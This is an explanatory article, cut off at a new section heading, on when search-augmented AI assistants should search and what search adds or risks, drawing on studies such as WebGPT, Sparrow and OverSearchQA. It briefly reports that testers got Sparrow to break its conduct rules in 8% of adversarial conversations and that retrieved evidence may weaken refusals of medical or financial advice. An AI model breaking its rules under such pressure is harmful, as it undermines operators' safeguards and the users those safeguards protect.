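# When a conversational AI should consult external sources: what search adds to an answer and what it puts at risk

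## What it means for an assistant to consult outside sources

A conversational AI assistant is a program that answers questions and requests typed in ordinary language. It is built on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous collection of documents to predict text. Many assistants can also use a search engine. For each question, such an assistant can answer from what the model learned in training, look something up first, ask the user what they mean, or decline to answer.

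Often the choice is easy. An assistant can name the capital of Peru without searching, but it has to search to find out whether the trains are running this morning. If a user asks when the match starts without saying which match, the assistant should ask. If a user wants next week's lottery numbers, it should say that nobody can know them yet. And if a man wants the new address of an ex-partner who has cut off contact, the assistant should not give it to him, even if a search would find it in seconds.

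Deciding whether to search is harder when the wrong choice looks right. A model may have learned an answer that was correct two years ago but is now out of date. A search engine will return pages for almost any string of words, including a question that has no answer. *Over-searching*, or searching when it cannot improve the response, is common enough that *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) is devoted to it.

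### The basic terms

*Parametric knowledge* is the information a model can produce from its weights alone, which are the numbers that training adjusts. A model without access to outside sources will still write "Lima" when asked for the capital of Peru. The *training cutoff* is the date at which the training text ends. A model whose training text ends in spring 2024 cannot name the winner of that summer's European football championship without looking it up.

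Outdated facts are a worse problem with a training cutoff than missing ones, since a model can at least acknowledge that it lacks a fact. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022), a paper on Google's dialogue model of that name, illustrates this with the age of the tennis player Rafael Nadal. The model's draft answer gives his age as 31, a lookup returns 35, and the model rewrites the sentence. Nothing in the draft showed that it was out of date. A bigger model with a better memory would not have helped, because the fact itself had changed.

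*Retrieval* means fetching documents from a fixed collection or the open web and placing them in the model's input, as when software pastes a train timetable above a question about the last train home. *Retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, is the design in which the model receives retrieved documents together with the question. A company help desk that pulls two pages of the manual for each customer query works this way. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) named the design and called the document store "non-parametric memory" because it sits outside the model's weights. An operator can update what the system can say by replacing the store with a newer one. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) notes that the design requires extra storage and extra computation for each answer.

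A *search agent* decides for itself whether to search, writes its own queries and may search several times before it answers. If someone asks which of two phones has the better camera, the agent might run one search for each phone and a third for a side-by-side test.

*Grounding* means basing an answer on retrieved text so that a reader can check the claims against that text. An answer that gives a museum's opening hours and links to the museum's page is grounded. If the answer adds that entry is free on Sundays, but the page doesn't include that, the addition is an *unsupported claim*, even if it is true.

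*Abstention* is withholding a definite answer because the question cannot be answered or the model does not know the answer. Saying "I don't know" to the lottery question is abstention, and so is asking which match the user has in mind. *Refusal* is declining a request because fulfilling it would be harmful, as with the ex-partner's address. The two can look much the same to the user, but finding the missing fact through a search removes the reason for abstaining, while finding the address does not change the reason for refusing.

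### One question from start to finish

Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, give the example question "which country got the most medals in the last Winter Olympics?" When they published in March 2022, this meant the Beijing Games, which had ended a few weeks earlier. The same question now refers to the Milan-Cortina Games of February 2026.

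The assistant has to decide whether to search. According to Google's developer documentation for its Gemini models, the model analyses the prompt and determines whether a search can improve the answer. Here the word "last" in the question should prompt a search, because a model trained on text from before February 2026 would otherwise report the Beijing result, in a sentence that reads as smoothly as a correct one.

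Then the model writes a query, which need not repeat the user's sentence. A search for "last Winter Olympics medals" may return pages from 2022 and 2018, so a better query names the year, as in "2026 Winter Olympics medal table". GopherCite, the system that Menick and colleagues built at the AI company DeepMind, instead sent the user's question to Google Search unchanged.

The model only produces text, and a separate program runs the search. When the software around the model detects a query in this text, it sends the query off and puts the results into the model's input. Anthropic says its Claude models work this way, with Claude determining when to search and Anthropic's servers running the search.

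The model then has to read the results. Medal tables rank countries by golds or by total medals, and a different country may lead each. The user asked for the most medals, so the total is the relevant column. If the first page lists only golds, a search agent can look for another; according to Anthropic's documentation, it can search several times within one request. Once the model has the answer, it writes a sentence with the country and the number and links to the page. The user can then check the figure in a few seconds without repeating the search.

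The page on Anthropic's *web search tool* shows a run of this kind for an easier question, the birth date of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. The model writes that it will search, sends the query "claude shannon birth date", receives the Wikipedia article and answers April 30, 1916, with a citation. The date is almost certainly in any large model's training data. The search adds a page to check it against, which may not be worth the lookup for a fact this settled.

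### False answers and harmful answers

An answer can be false, or it can be true and still do harm. People often call both problems "unsafe AI", which causes a lot of confusion about search.

Suppose a man asks for the home address of a nurse he has been threatening. A more accurate answer would be more harmful, because the right address would put her in danger and a wrong one might well protect her.

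An answer can be harmful because it is false. If an assistant gives the wrong dose of a children's painkiller, looking up the correct dose removes both the error and the harm. But search doesn't prevent every harm, because grounding tests only whether a page supports a claim. An answer that reveals a nurse's address passes that test if a page lists the address correctly. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) notes in passing that an agent may need rules that teach it to keep private information private even when it is available on the open web.

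Glaese and colleagues ran into this problem with their own system, a DeepMind dialogue agent called Sparrow. Training made Sparrow more resistant to most attempts to make it break its rules, but brought no improvement on several rules, including those against giving medical and legal advice. They offer three possible explanations. They had collected less training data for those rules, many of the people who rated answers had never worked with the rules, and Sparrow often found convincing search results to support medical or financial answers that it was not supposed to give. They did not test these explanations against one another, so how much search contributed is unknown. Its contribution is plausible, because a rater who sees a confident answer beside a matching quotation has a reason to like it. Retrieved text may also weaken a model's refusals more directly.

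Grounding also doesn't fully prevent false answers. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out popular misconceptions. Raters who saw each answer with its quotation found 59.3% of the answers plausible and supported. When people judged the same answers without the quotations, against the dataset's suggested right and wrong answers, they rated only 22.2% both true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and supported this with a quotation about the company's slogan. Another answer said that firemen burn houses that contain controversial books, citing a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. The raters' comments suggest that they noticed the absurdity but marked the answers as supported because they had been asked about support.

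### Where the design came from

Computer systems looked things up well before chatbots did. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, combined machine learning with an external store of knowledge. The four systems that set the pattern for today's assistants appeared between December 2021 and September 2022.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step, the model received a written summary of the question and the current page, then issued one command: send a query to Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll, go back, or quote a passage. Quoting saved the passage with its page title and domain. When browsing ended, the model wrote its answer from the question and the saved passages. The model could also issue a command to end the session without an answer if the question was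 nonsensical or controversial.

People first demonstrated the task about 6,000 times. They then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and a second model, a *reward model*, learned from these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time. This small advantage was measured on a narrow task, since nearly all the questions came from a single Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

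On TruthfulQA, WebGPT gave more true answers than plain GPT-3 but fewer than people did. It tried to answer almost every question, while GPT-3, under a prompt meant to make it helpful, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of them. One of WebGPT's answers falsely claimed that a wish can come true by the power of thought.

LaMDA worked in the opposite order, drafting an answer from memory and then researching it. In one conversation, the draft claimed that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired the painter Miró. The dates rule this out, because he was active from 1918 to the late 1960s and her first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. The model then sent two queries about the pair to its search tool, found nothing to support the claim, and replaced it with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's practice of Japanese flower arrangement.

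The more lasting contribution of Thoppilan and colleagues is probably how they measured the model's responses. They defined *groundedness* as the share of responses with claims about the outside world in which authoritative sources can support those claims. They measured *safety* separately, with its own objectives, rater labels and training conversations, some of which people had deliberately steered towards unsafe responses. The finished model scored 73.2% on groundedness, so more than a quarter of its factual responses had no known source.

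The two scores also responded differently to model size: a larger model was better grounded but hardly any safer. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected size to do little for safety, because a model trained only to predict the next word imitates both the safe and the unsafe parts of its training text. The scores were not fully separate, though, since the round of training aimed at quality and safety also raised groundedness.

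GopherCite was distinctive in requiring verbatim quotations. The software restricted the model's output so that anything presented as a quote had to match the retrieved page word for word. On a selection of questions that people had typed into Google, raters found 80% of its answers both plausible and supported. When the system could decline the third of questions it was least sure about, the figure for the rest rose to 90%. The operator can choose how many questions to leave unanswered in exchange for better answers to the others.

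Sparrow showed its evidence beside its answers, and DeepMind also trained it on 23 rules of conduct, such as a ban on threats and a ban on financial advice. For each reply it wrote four answers without searching and four from search results, then kept the one with the highest score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{P}}{e^{P}+e^{\bar{P}}}\times\left(r_1 r_2\cdots r_n\right)^{1/n}$$

In the left factor, *P* is a prediction of how much people would like the answer, and *P̄* is its average. Evidence counts here because *P* tended to be high for factual answers with clear supporting evidence. In the right factor, each *r* is the estimated probability that the answer follows one of the *n* rules of conduct.

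The formula lets an answer's appeal make up for a likely broken rule. In an invented example, an answer has a 1% chance of keeping one rule and is certain to keep the other 22. Its right factor, for rule-keeping, is still about 0.82. If people like the answer well enough for a left factor of 0.8, it scores about 0.65, while an answer of average appeal that is certain to keep every rule scores 0.5. This scoring was only one part of Sparrow's training. In the actual tests, raters found the evidence-backed answers of Glaese and colleagues' best model plausible and supported 78% of the time. That figure can't be used to work out how often people could make the model break a given rule, which they managed in 8% of conversations when they tried.

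Search has since become a standard function of assistants. Developers who build on Gemini or Claude enable it by adding a search tool to the request. Google's example adds the tool to a request about who won Euro 2024. Once the tool is available, the model decides for each question whether to use it.

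## When a search improves an answer and when it makes it worse

A simple rule for deciding whether to search is to compare the value of two options, answering from memory and looking something up first. An option's value is the benefit of a right response times the chance of getting one, minus the loss from a wrong response times its chance, minus the harm of an unsafe response times its chance, minus the cost in time and money:

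$$V = B\,p_{\text{right}} - L\,p_{\text{wrong}} - H\,p_{\text{unsafe}} - C$$

The assistant should search when *V* is higher for searching than for answering from memory. Abstaining can also be a right response. The chances of a right, a wrong and an unsafe response need not add up to one. For example, a model that admits it can't recall the height of a church is neither right nor wrong, and giving the nurse's correct address to the man who threatens her is both right and unsafe. For most everyday questions, the harm term is near zero whether or not the assistant searches. It matters mainly where retrieved text weakens a refusal.

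To illustrate the rule with invented numbers, suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and each search subtracts 1. A model with a 99% chance of naming the capital of Peru correctly from memory scores 9.8 on average. If a search leaves that chance at 99%, the score drops to 8.8. Asked who won the most medals at the last Winter Olympics, the same model might have a 20% chance of being right from memory and a 90% chance after a search. It would then average −6 from memory and 7 with a search.

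Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, divide the decision in a similar way. They ask whether the model can do an acceptable job alone (need), how much the tool changes the result (utility), and whether the change is worth the resources the tool uses (affordability). They also point out that need limits utility, because a search can't improve an answer that is already perfect, though it can still make it worse.

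### New facts, settled facts and obscure facts

Search improves answers most when the facts are newer than the model's training. For *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 200 multiple-choice questions from news of 17 and 18 November 2025, which to their knowledge was after the training cutoffs of the five commercial models they tested. One question was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi that day. Without search, GPT-5 mini answered 37% of the questions correctly and Grok 4 Fast answered 24%. With search, both reached 83%.

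The figures without search probably overstate how well a model answers from memory, because the test questions came with four answer options, which a user typing the question into a chat window wouldn't provide. When GPT-5 mini did commit to an answer, it was right 72% of the time, far above the 25% expected from blind guessing, so the options must have helped.

Pathirage and Srijomkwan also wrote 200 questions about widely known facts, such as which international agreement regulates the trade in conventional arms. Without search, all five models answered between 98.5% and 99.5% of them correctly, so search could have added at most 1.5 percentage points. These models are older and smaller than the current leaders, but that should not much affect either half of the result. Newer models answer questions about settled facts at least as well, and no model's training data includes events that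 happened after it was collected.

The benefit of searching is harder to predict for obscure facts. The model's memory is likely to fail, so it has more need to search, but the search may fail too. In one test, Wu and colleagues asked models to describe 500 people, products and other entities that real users had mentioned in chat logs. Without search, GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model, wrote 350 descriptions that scored low or middling for factual accuracy. Searching improved only 44% of those. The search tool returned five results, each with a title, a short extract and a link, and a tool that opened the pages might have done better.

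Sometimes the collection being searched doesn't contain the fact. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, tried 500 questions about rarely mentioned subjects on a collection of half a million Wikipedia passages. None of the retrieval methods found a passage that answered any of them.

Real requests mix all of these kinds. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the same 1,000 user prompts to four models released in 2026. They reran the prompts for which each model chose to search, this time with search switched off, and had a model judge score both sets of responses on a scale up to 5. Searching raised the factuality score of GPT-5.3-chat from 2.81 to 3.50, of Grok-4.3 from 3.30 to 3.81 and of DeepSeek-v4-flash from 2.50 to 3.13. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score fell from 3.41 to 3.29 with search. Its responses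 became more complete but less relevant.

Claude searched on 825 of the 1,000 prompts and GPT on only 140. Searching where there was nothing to gain may partly explain Claude's result, but it can't be the whole reason, because Grok searched on 766 and still improved. The judge's scores are also fairly imprecise for measuring a difference of 0.12, since they came within one point of human scores in only 67% to 77% of cases.

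### Questions that have no single answer

"What is the capital of Georgia?" has two good answers, Tbilisi for the country and Atlanta for the American state. A model that works from memory has learned about both places and may name both or ask which one the user means. Suppose it searches instead, and the top three results are all accurate pages about Tbilisi that don't mention the American state. The model replies "Tbilisi" with a link that supports the answer, but a student revising for a test on the fifty states would learn the wrong capital.

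That scenario is invented, but the question is an example from *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a study from Apple and Duke University. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) published the conference version as *Over-Searching in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*. The same thing happens with other questions in their transcripts. Asked "Who was playing when the shooting started?", a small Llama model without search replied that there had been many shootings and asked which one was meant. With one search, it described the killing of the guitarist Darrell Abbott at a nightclub in Columbus, Ohio, in 2004.

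The best response to an ambiguous question, then, usually takes less work than a search. "Tbilisi, or Atlanta if you mean the US state" fits on one line and is right on both readings. Asking the user makes more sense when there are too many readings to list, as with the shooting.

A question can also rest on a *false premise*, an assumption that isn't true. "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is an example from the same study. A search could help by returning a page that says tigers give birth to live cubs, but it can also return something that only fits the question's wording. Asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search answered that dragons are mythical. With search, it found two lizards called water dragons, which eat small rodents, and offered them as dragons that eat cotton rats. Qwen3-235B correctly answered from memory that a Korean music awards show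 had no "rookie of the year" prize, but after four searches it gave the basketball player LaMelo Ball as its answer.

Search can't find an answer that doesn't exist yet. A search for the winner of the 2030 World Cup will return predictions and betting odds. Search also can't find the answer to a question about the past that nobody has settled. Kimi-K2 said that Atlantis has no accepted location when it answered without search, but after one search it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

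These transcripts illustrate the failure, and Xie and colleagues picked them for that purpose, so they say nothing about how often it happens.

The rule is harder to apply to requests for opinion or comfort, which appear in neither OverSearchQA, the benchmark that Xie and colleagues built, nor the news questions. If someone writes that their dog died this morning, there is no missing fact to find, and a search would probably delay the reply and add generic advice. If someone asks whether a poem they wrote is any good, the model already has the poem. But to give a useful opinion about a phone released last week, the model first needs to find out what the phone does. The rule therefore suggests searching only for facts that an opinion depends on, though this is an inference from the rule and not a test result.

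### What OverSearchQA found

OverSearchQA contains 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The other half are unanswerable: 146 have an unknown answer, 192 have a false premise, and 256 have *underspecified context*, meaning they are ambiguous or leave out something essential. Xie and colleagues selected these by hand from existing datasets. They excluded, for instance, a question about when a television character died. The character was alive when the original dataset labelled the question unanswerable, but later episodes might have changed that.

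They then gave each type an equal number of answerable questions of similar meaning and length. For example, the question about tigers' eggs is paired with one about how many cubs a tiger bears. Without this matching, a model might search more on one half only because its questions were longer or more obscure. The benchmark's answers can become outdated, though. One answerable question asks where the last World Cup was held and gives the answer as Qatar, but the 2026 tournament has since been held in North America.

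Nine models answered every question twice, once from memory and once with a search tool that they could choose to use up to ten times. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, were GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, Kimi-K2, two versions of Qwen3-235B, two Llama models, Mistral-Small-24B and Hermes3-3B. Each search returned three passages of about 100 words from an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. On a sample of 100, it agreed with a human annotator 84% of the time about whether a model had abstained.

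With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. Xie and colleagues report these as relative changes, a 24.0% gain and a 12.8% loss, which equal 13.3 and 7.0 percentage points.

The loss also depends heavily on one model. Hermes3-3B, among the smallest tested, abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search and 27.5% with it. The other eight models averaged 52.7% without search and 50.2% with it. (The published average of 54.7% also appears to be a mistake, since the nine scores average 53.6%.) The last column of this table leaves out Hermes3-3B, and its figures are calculated from the published scores.

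| Type of question | Right answers to answerable questions, without and with search | Correct abstention, without and with search | Correct abstention, eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | 40.7% → 60.2% | 65.0% → 60.4% | 63.1% → 63.5% |
| False premise | 50.8% → 65.3% | 69.6% → 60.7% | 67.8% → 64.1% |
| Underspecified context | 73.8% → 80.6% | 27.7% → 22.0% | 27.1% → 23.2% |
| All | 55.5% → 68.8% | 54.7% → 47.7% | 52.7% → 50.2% |

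Search did not hurt the eight models' performance on questions with unknown answers. It did on questions with false premises or missing context, for which the web is full of text that almost fits. Search only partly explains the low scores for missing context, because even without a search tool, the models asked for clarification or otherwise held back on barely a quarter of these questions.

The main finding of Xie and colleagues holds, but it is weaker than the averages suggest. Search increased every model's share of right answers, usually by ten points or more. It made seven of the other eight models slightly worse at declining to answer, and Kimi-K2 half a point better.

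### Longer searches, worse pages and earlier questions

Xie and colleagues tested whether allowing more searches improves answers by giving o4-mini OpenAI's own search tool and varying the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Accuracy over both halves of the benchmark rose from 57.4% with no search to 60.9% with a maximum of three, but was 60.1% with a maximum of nineteen. Correct abstention fell from 52.3% to 46.3%. The extra searches therefore did not improve overall accuracy, and they made the model more willing to answer unanswerable questions.

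They also took the questions that six models got right and cut the searches short to see when the correct answer first became available. The models averaged 0.62 searches per question, but 0.36 would have been enough.

There is less evidence on the effect of reasoning. Some models write out many intermediate steps before answering, and developers can set how much effort they put into this. Raising o4-mini's effort from low to high moved answer accuracy from 74.1% to 74.6% and abstention from 46.6% to 45.4%. With 594 questions of each kind, that is about three more right answers and seven fewer correct abstentions, which could easily be chance.

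*Deep research* systems, which run long series of searches and then write up the results, show a clearer pattern. Of the three OpenAI configurations in the comparison, o4-mini-deep-research had the best answer accuracy, the worst abstention, and by far the highest cost.

Bad pages increase the computation a model needs more than they lower its accuracy. Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with C5, a noisy collection of web text from which they had removed Wikipedia's pages. Answer accuracy for six models fell from 71.4% to 70.1% and abstention hardly changed, but the models used 3.6 times as much computation per correct answer. Live web search gave the highest answer accuracy, 72.3%, and the lowest abstention, 46.5%, possibly because someone on the open web has written an answer to almost everything.

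Earlier questions in a conversation can also affect whether a model abstains. GPT-4o-mini was less likely to abstain on an unanswerable question after a run of answerable ones. After a run of unanswerable questions, its abstention held steady or improved slightly. This test covered only one model, so it is suggestive at best, but the result is worrying because most conversations consist mainly of answerable questions.

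How often models correctly abstained varied widely with the content of the pages they retrieved. *Negative evidence* is text indicating that a question has no answer, such as an article explaining that Atlantis is a literary invention. Depending on the model, correct abstention rates were 89% to 99% when all the retrieved evidence was negative, but 16% to 20% when all of it seemed to support an answer.

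The gap may not be entirely due to the pages, because the questions that have negative evidence on Wikipedia are often famous puzzles and myths, which a model may well abstain on anyway. A more direct test was to add ten artificial documents for each question explaining why the answer was unavailable. That raised average abstention by only 3.6 points, perhaps because the search tool seldom ranked the new documents near the top. Negative evidence is also scarce, since people rarely write a page to say, for example, that tigers don't lay eggs. It made up between 13% and 22% of the documents that five models retrieved for unanswerable questions.

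### What a right response costs

To compare costs, Xie and colleagues defined *Tokens Per Correctness*, or TPC. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which companies charge for language models. TPC adds up the cost of all the questions and divides it by the number of right responses:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of right responses}}$$

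For each question *q*, the model writes *g* tokens, reads *x* tokens and runs *s* searches. Reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, and each search costs as much as writing 500 tokens. A correct abstention counts as a right response.

In an invented example, a model answers ten questions from memory. It reads 40 tokens and writes 100 for each question, which counts as 100 + 10 = 110 tokens. It gets four right, so its TPC is 1,100 / 4 = 275. With one search per question, it reads 800 tokens and writes 100, which counts as 100 + 200 + 500 = 800 tokens. It then gets five right, and its TPC is 8,000 / 5 = 1,600. Searching adds 6,900 tokens to the total and produces one more correct answer.

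In the test, average TPC doubled from 382 to 765 when the models could search. The deep research system's TPC was about 38,900, which is 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini without search and 38 times that of o4-mini with an ordinary search tool.

Xie and colleagues count each search as 500 tokens, which looks much too low. They derive this figure from a search service that charges $5 for 1,000 queries and a model that charges $0.60 for a million written tokens. At those prices, one search costs as much as about 8,300 tokens, which would raise the TPC in the invented case from 1,600 to about 17,300. Correcting the error would strengthen their point about cost, because searching was more expensive than they calculated.

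Another weakness of TPC as a guide to over-searching is that it rises whenever a model writes more, even if the model doesn't search more. Setting o4-mini to high reasoning effort nearly tripled its TPC, but longer reasoning alone could account for much of that increase. TPC also leaves out two terms of the decision rule, because confident wrong answers and harmful answers add nothing to it beyond their tokens.

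### Why averages make a poor rule

Suppose an operator has to choose between giving a model its search tool for every question and never giving it one. The averages from OverSearchQA show when the tool pays off. Let *u* be the share of questions that are unanswerable. The tool gains 13.3 points on the answerable questions and loses 7.0 on the rest, so it raises the share of right responses as long as

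$$13.3\,(1-u) > 7.0\,u, \quad\text{or}\quad u < \frac{13.3}{20.3} \approx 66\%$$

If answering an unanswerable question does three times as much damage as failing an answerable one, the 7.0 becomes 21.0 and the threshold falls to 13.3 / 34.3, or about 39%. Both thresholds are calculated from Xie and colleagues' averages and are not findings of theirs. They ignore the time and other resources that searching takes, and they shift a lot with the choice of models. Without Hermes3-3B, they rise to about 84% and 63%.

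Few assistants are likely to have users who ask unanswerable questions that often, so on this arithmetic it is nearly always better to have the tool. But the operator can also allow search for some questions and not others. Suppose 30 out of 100 questions are unanswerable. On the published averages, a model gets about 55 right without search and about 62 with it. If it searched only on the answerable questions, it would get between 64 and 65, because it would keep the whole gain on those and avoid the loss on the rest. It would also run 30 fewer searches, and fewer still if it skipped settled facts it already knew.

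Wu and colleagues measured a larger version of this effect. On their task of describing entities, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 when it never searched and 0.86 when it always did. Choosing the better of the two responses for each question raised the score to 0.94, with searches on 39% of the questions. The first two scores were close because searching helped a good deal on some questions and hurt on others.

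The 0.94 is an upper limit that no real system could reach, since it comes from comparing the results after the fact. Some of the gap may also be luck, because GPT-5.5's responses vary between runs, and the better of two attempts will tend to beat either one even if search does nothing. When the model decided for itself whether to search, it scored 0.85, the same as with no search.

An assistant therefore has to recognise what kind of question it has been asked, which isn't always easy. The answerable and unanswerable questions in OverSearchQA are similar in topic and length, so neither feature separates them. Blanket instructions don't work well either. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found that prompts telling models to use tools less also cut the calls that hard tasks needed. Developers can train a model to search less often for things it already knows, as *SAAS* (2026)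 did with partial success. Even rough sorting would help with clear cases, such as a question about who won an event in 2030, where the date shows that the event hasn't happened yet.

### Models that lose answers they knew

So far, the losses from searching have mostly involved unanswerable questions. Pandey's study of small models also found losses on ordinary questions that the models had already answered correctly.

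Pandey tested five models with between 360 million and 8 billion parameters. For the four smaller ones, Pandey began the main experiment by running each model without documents and marking the questions it got right as known. Each model then answered again with retrieved passages in its input. The largest of these four, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, got only 48.8% of its known questions right this time. In a second version, Pandey made sure the top passage contained the correct answer, and the model still got only 58.4% right.

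Documents did help with some of the questions it hadn't known. With ordinary retrieval, the 7-billion model got 8.0% of those right, and with the guaranteed passage 14.6%. Since it had known 18.5% of the questions at the start, the net effect of ordinary retrieval was

$$0.815 \times 8.0 - 0.185 \times 51.2 \approx -3 \text{ percentage points}$$

With the guaranteed passage, the net gain was 4.2 points. Telling a model that it could ignore the passages did not help much. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 19.5% without documents, 12.0% when told to answer from them, and 12.5% when told to use them only if they helped.

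Several features of the design make these losses look worse than they would be in a working assistant. The software added documents to every question, including the ones the model could already answer. Ordinary retrieval searched a collection that covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and its top five passages contained the answer for only 16.3% of all questions. Pandey also counted an answer as right only if it matched the reference answer almost word for word. The answer that the Eiffel Tower "was constructed between 1887 and 1889" got no credit, because the reference answer was "1889". Accepting such answers would raise the 14.6% to about 21%.

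Some of the answers were failures by any standard. For example, one model received a passage naming Andrew Lloyd Webber as the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* and replied that it could not determine who wrote the music.

The results of Xie and colleagues suggest that how search is set up matters at least as much as the model's size. Their 3-billion-parameter Llama model went from 43.3% to 64.2% on answerable questions when it could search. It could search all of Wikipedia and decide when to do so, and the grader accepted answers in different words. Pandey's 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 24.0% to between 16.5% and 17.5% on 200 questions with retrieval. Retrieval doesn't necessarily make a small model's answers worse, but it probably will if the model is given irrelevant passages it didn't search for.

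Pandey's study tested no model above 8 billion parameters. Larger models do seem less likely to change their answers, but size doesn't remove the problem, at least for long answers. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested eleven models from five families and found that retrieved documents seldom made their answers worse, although long answers were affected more than short ones. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues found that of the 150 descriptions GPT-OSS-120B had written well from memory, 32% got worse after a search.

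Larger models also often gain less from retrieval, because they have learned more in training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) used retrieval to help models sort messages into seven categories of risk. GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, improved enough to match the larger ones, which barely changed and sometimes abandoned a correct judgement when given the retrieved text. *M4-RAG* (2025), which tested questions involving images, also found that the benefit shrank as models grew. Both tests used questions whose answers a larger model could have learned in training, an advantage it would not have had on the November news questions.

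## How an assistant decides whether to search

The rule for weighing a search against memory depends on how likely the assistant's memory is to be right and how much a search would help. The assistant can't know either before it answers, so it has to guess. Developers can guide the guess with written instructions, measurements of the model's uncertainty, or training on good and bad decisions.

### Written instructions

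A company or developer can place an instruction in the model's input before the user's question. The model processes both, then either calls the search tool or answers without it. Google and Anthropic leave this choice to their models, but a developer can write a more specific rule. For their test of commercial models, Pathirage and Srijomkwan wrote an instruction to search only for current information or for obscure facts that the model couldn't provide on its own.

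A model can often identify a question about a current topic from words such as "latest" or "today". Detecting a gap in its own knowledge is harder, because the wording of the question may give no hint of one.

The models in the test relied partly on a question's wording to decide whether to search. Of the 200 news questions, 117 contained an explicit time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the questions with a cue and 82% of those without. For Grok 4 Fast the figures were 99% and 77%, and for Mistral Small 34% and 2%. The hypothetical questions "Which company bought the airline in November 2025?" and "Which company bought the airline?" may need the same search, but the models are more likely to answer the second from memory.

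It is unclear how much the instruction mattered. Because of a programming error, GPT-5 mini never received it, yet the model searched on about 92% of the news questions and only 1% of those about settled facts. Grok received the instruction and searched at similar rates, 90% and 1%. GPT-5 mini's search pattern most likely came from its training.

Given the instruction, Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 news questions and answered 38 of those correctly. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, although its search tool could have found the information. The word "only" in the instruction may have discouraged searching, or the model may have failed to treat a missing fact as a reason to search. Pathirage and Srijomkwan ran each question once and under one instruction, so their results can't separate these explanations. They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5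 Flash, but their software didn't record those models' searches reliably.

### Signals of uncertainty

A developer can measure how uncertain a model is instead of asking it to notice a gap in its knowledge. Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software can trigger a search when the probability of the most likely answer falls below a threshold the developer chooses. For example, it might accept "Lima" as the capital of Peru at a probability of 0.98, but search for the height of a village church if the most likely figure gets 0.15.

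This signal fails when the model gives a wrong answer a high probability. A model trained on old text may do this with a tennis player's former age, because that age was correct when the text was written. Probabilities also depend on phrasing, so a model that strongly favors one date may still divide its probability between "1889" and "in 1889".

Checking whether repeated answers agree avoids the phrasing problem. The software runs the same question through the model ten times, with some randomness, and compares the meanings of the answers. Ten answers that all mean "Lima" suggest that the model learned the fact in training, while different heights for the same church, such as 48, 52 and 61 metres, suggest that it is making up the number. But the model can also repeat an outdated fact ten times, and generating ten answers may take more resources than the search they were meant to save.

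A *probe* is a small separate program that estimates the chance that the model will answer a question correctly. It reads the numbers inside the network while the model processes the question, so it can give an estimate before the model has written a word. Developers train it on questions for which they know whether the model answers correctly. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model usually don't have, and it may misjudge questions unlike those it was trained on.

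Models seem to have some usable information about what they know. When Pathirage and Srijomkwan took the search tool away, the five models chose "not enough information" on 43% to 77% of the news questions and on at most 0.5% of the settled ones. Time cues may explain part of that gap. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also cite Kadavath and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models could estimate fairly well whether their own answers to multiple-choice questions were correct. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that prompting alone doesn't produce good estimates but a small amount of extra training does.

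When an assistant uses its confidence to decide whether to search, its typical error is searching too little. In *To Search or Not to Search*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) criticize two earlier systems, FLARE and Adaptive-RAG, for this. FLARE relies on confidence estimates, and Adaptive-RAG uses a separate classifier to decide how much retrieval a question needs. Both reduce searching, but they tend to rely too much on the model's memory and stop searching too early.

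*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's confidence in its search queries is related to the accuracy of its answers. Four small search agents wrote five responses to each question, and the study measured a response's confidence as the lowest probability of any token in its search queries. It then compared the more and less confident responses on four sets of questions. The more confident responses were more accurate in 10 of the 16 comparisons, mostly by a few percentage points, and tied in the other 6. This suggests that a confident query is a sign of a search going well, but it is little evidence that the search was necessary, because a model can write a confident query for a fact it already knows.

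### Why rewarding the answer alone produces constant searching

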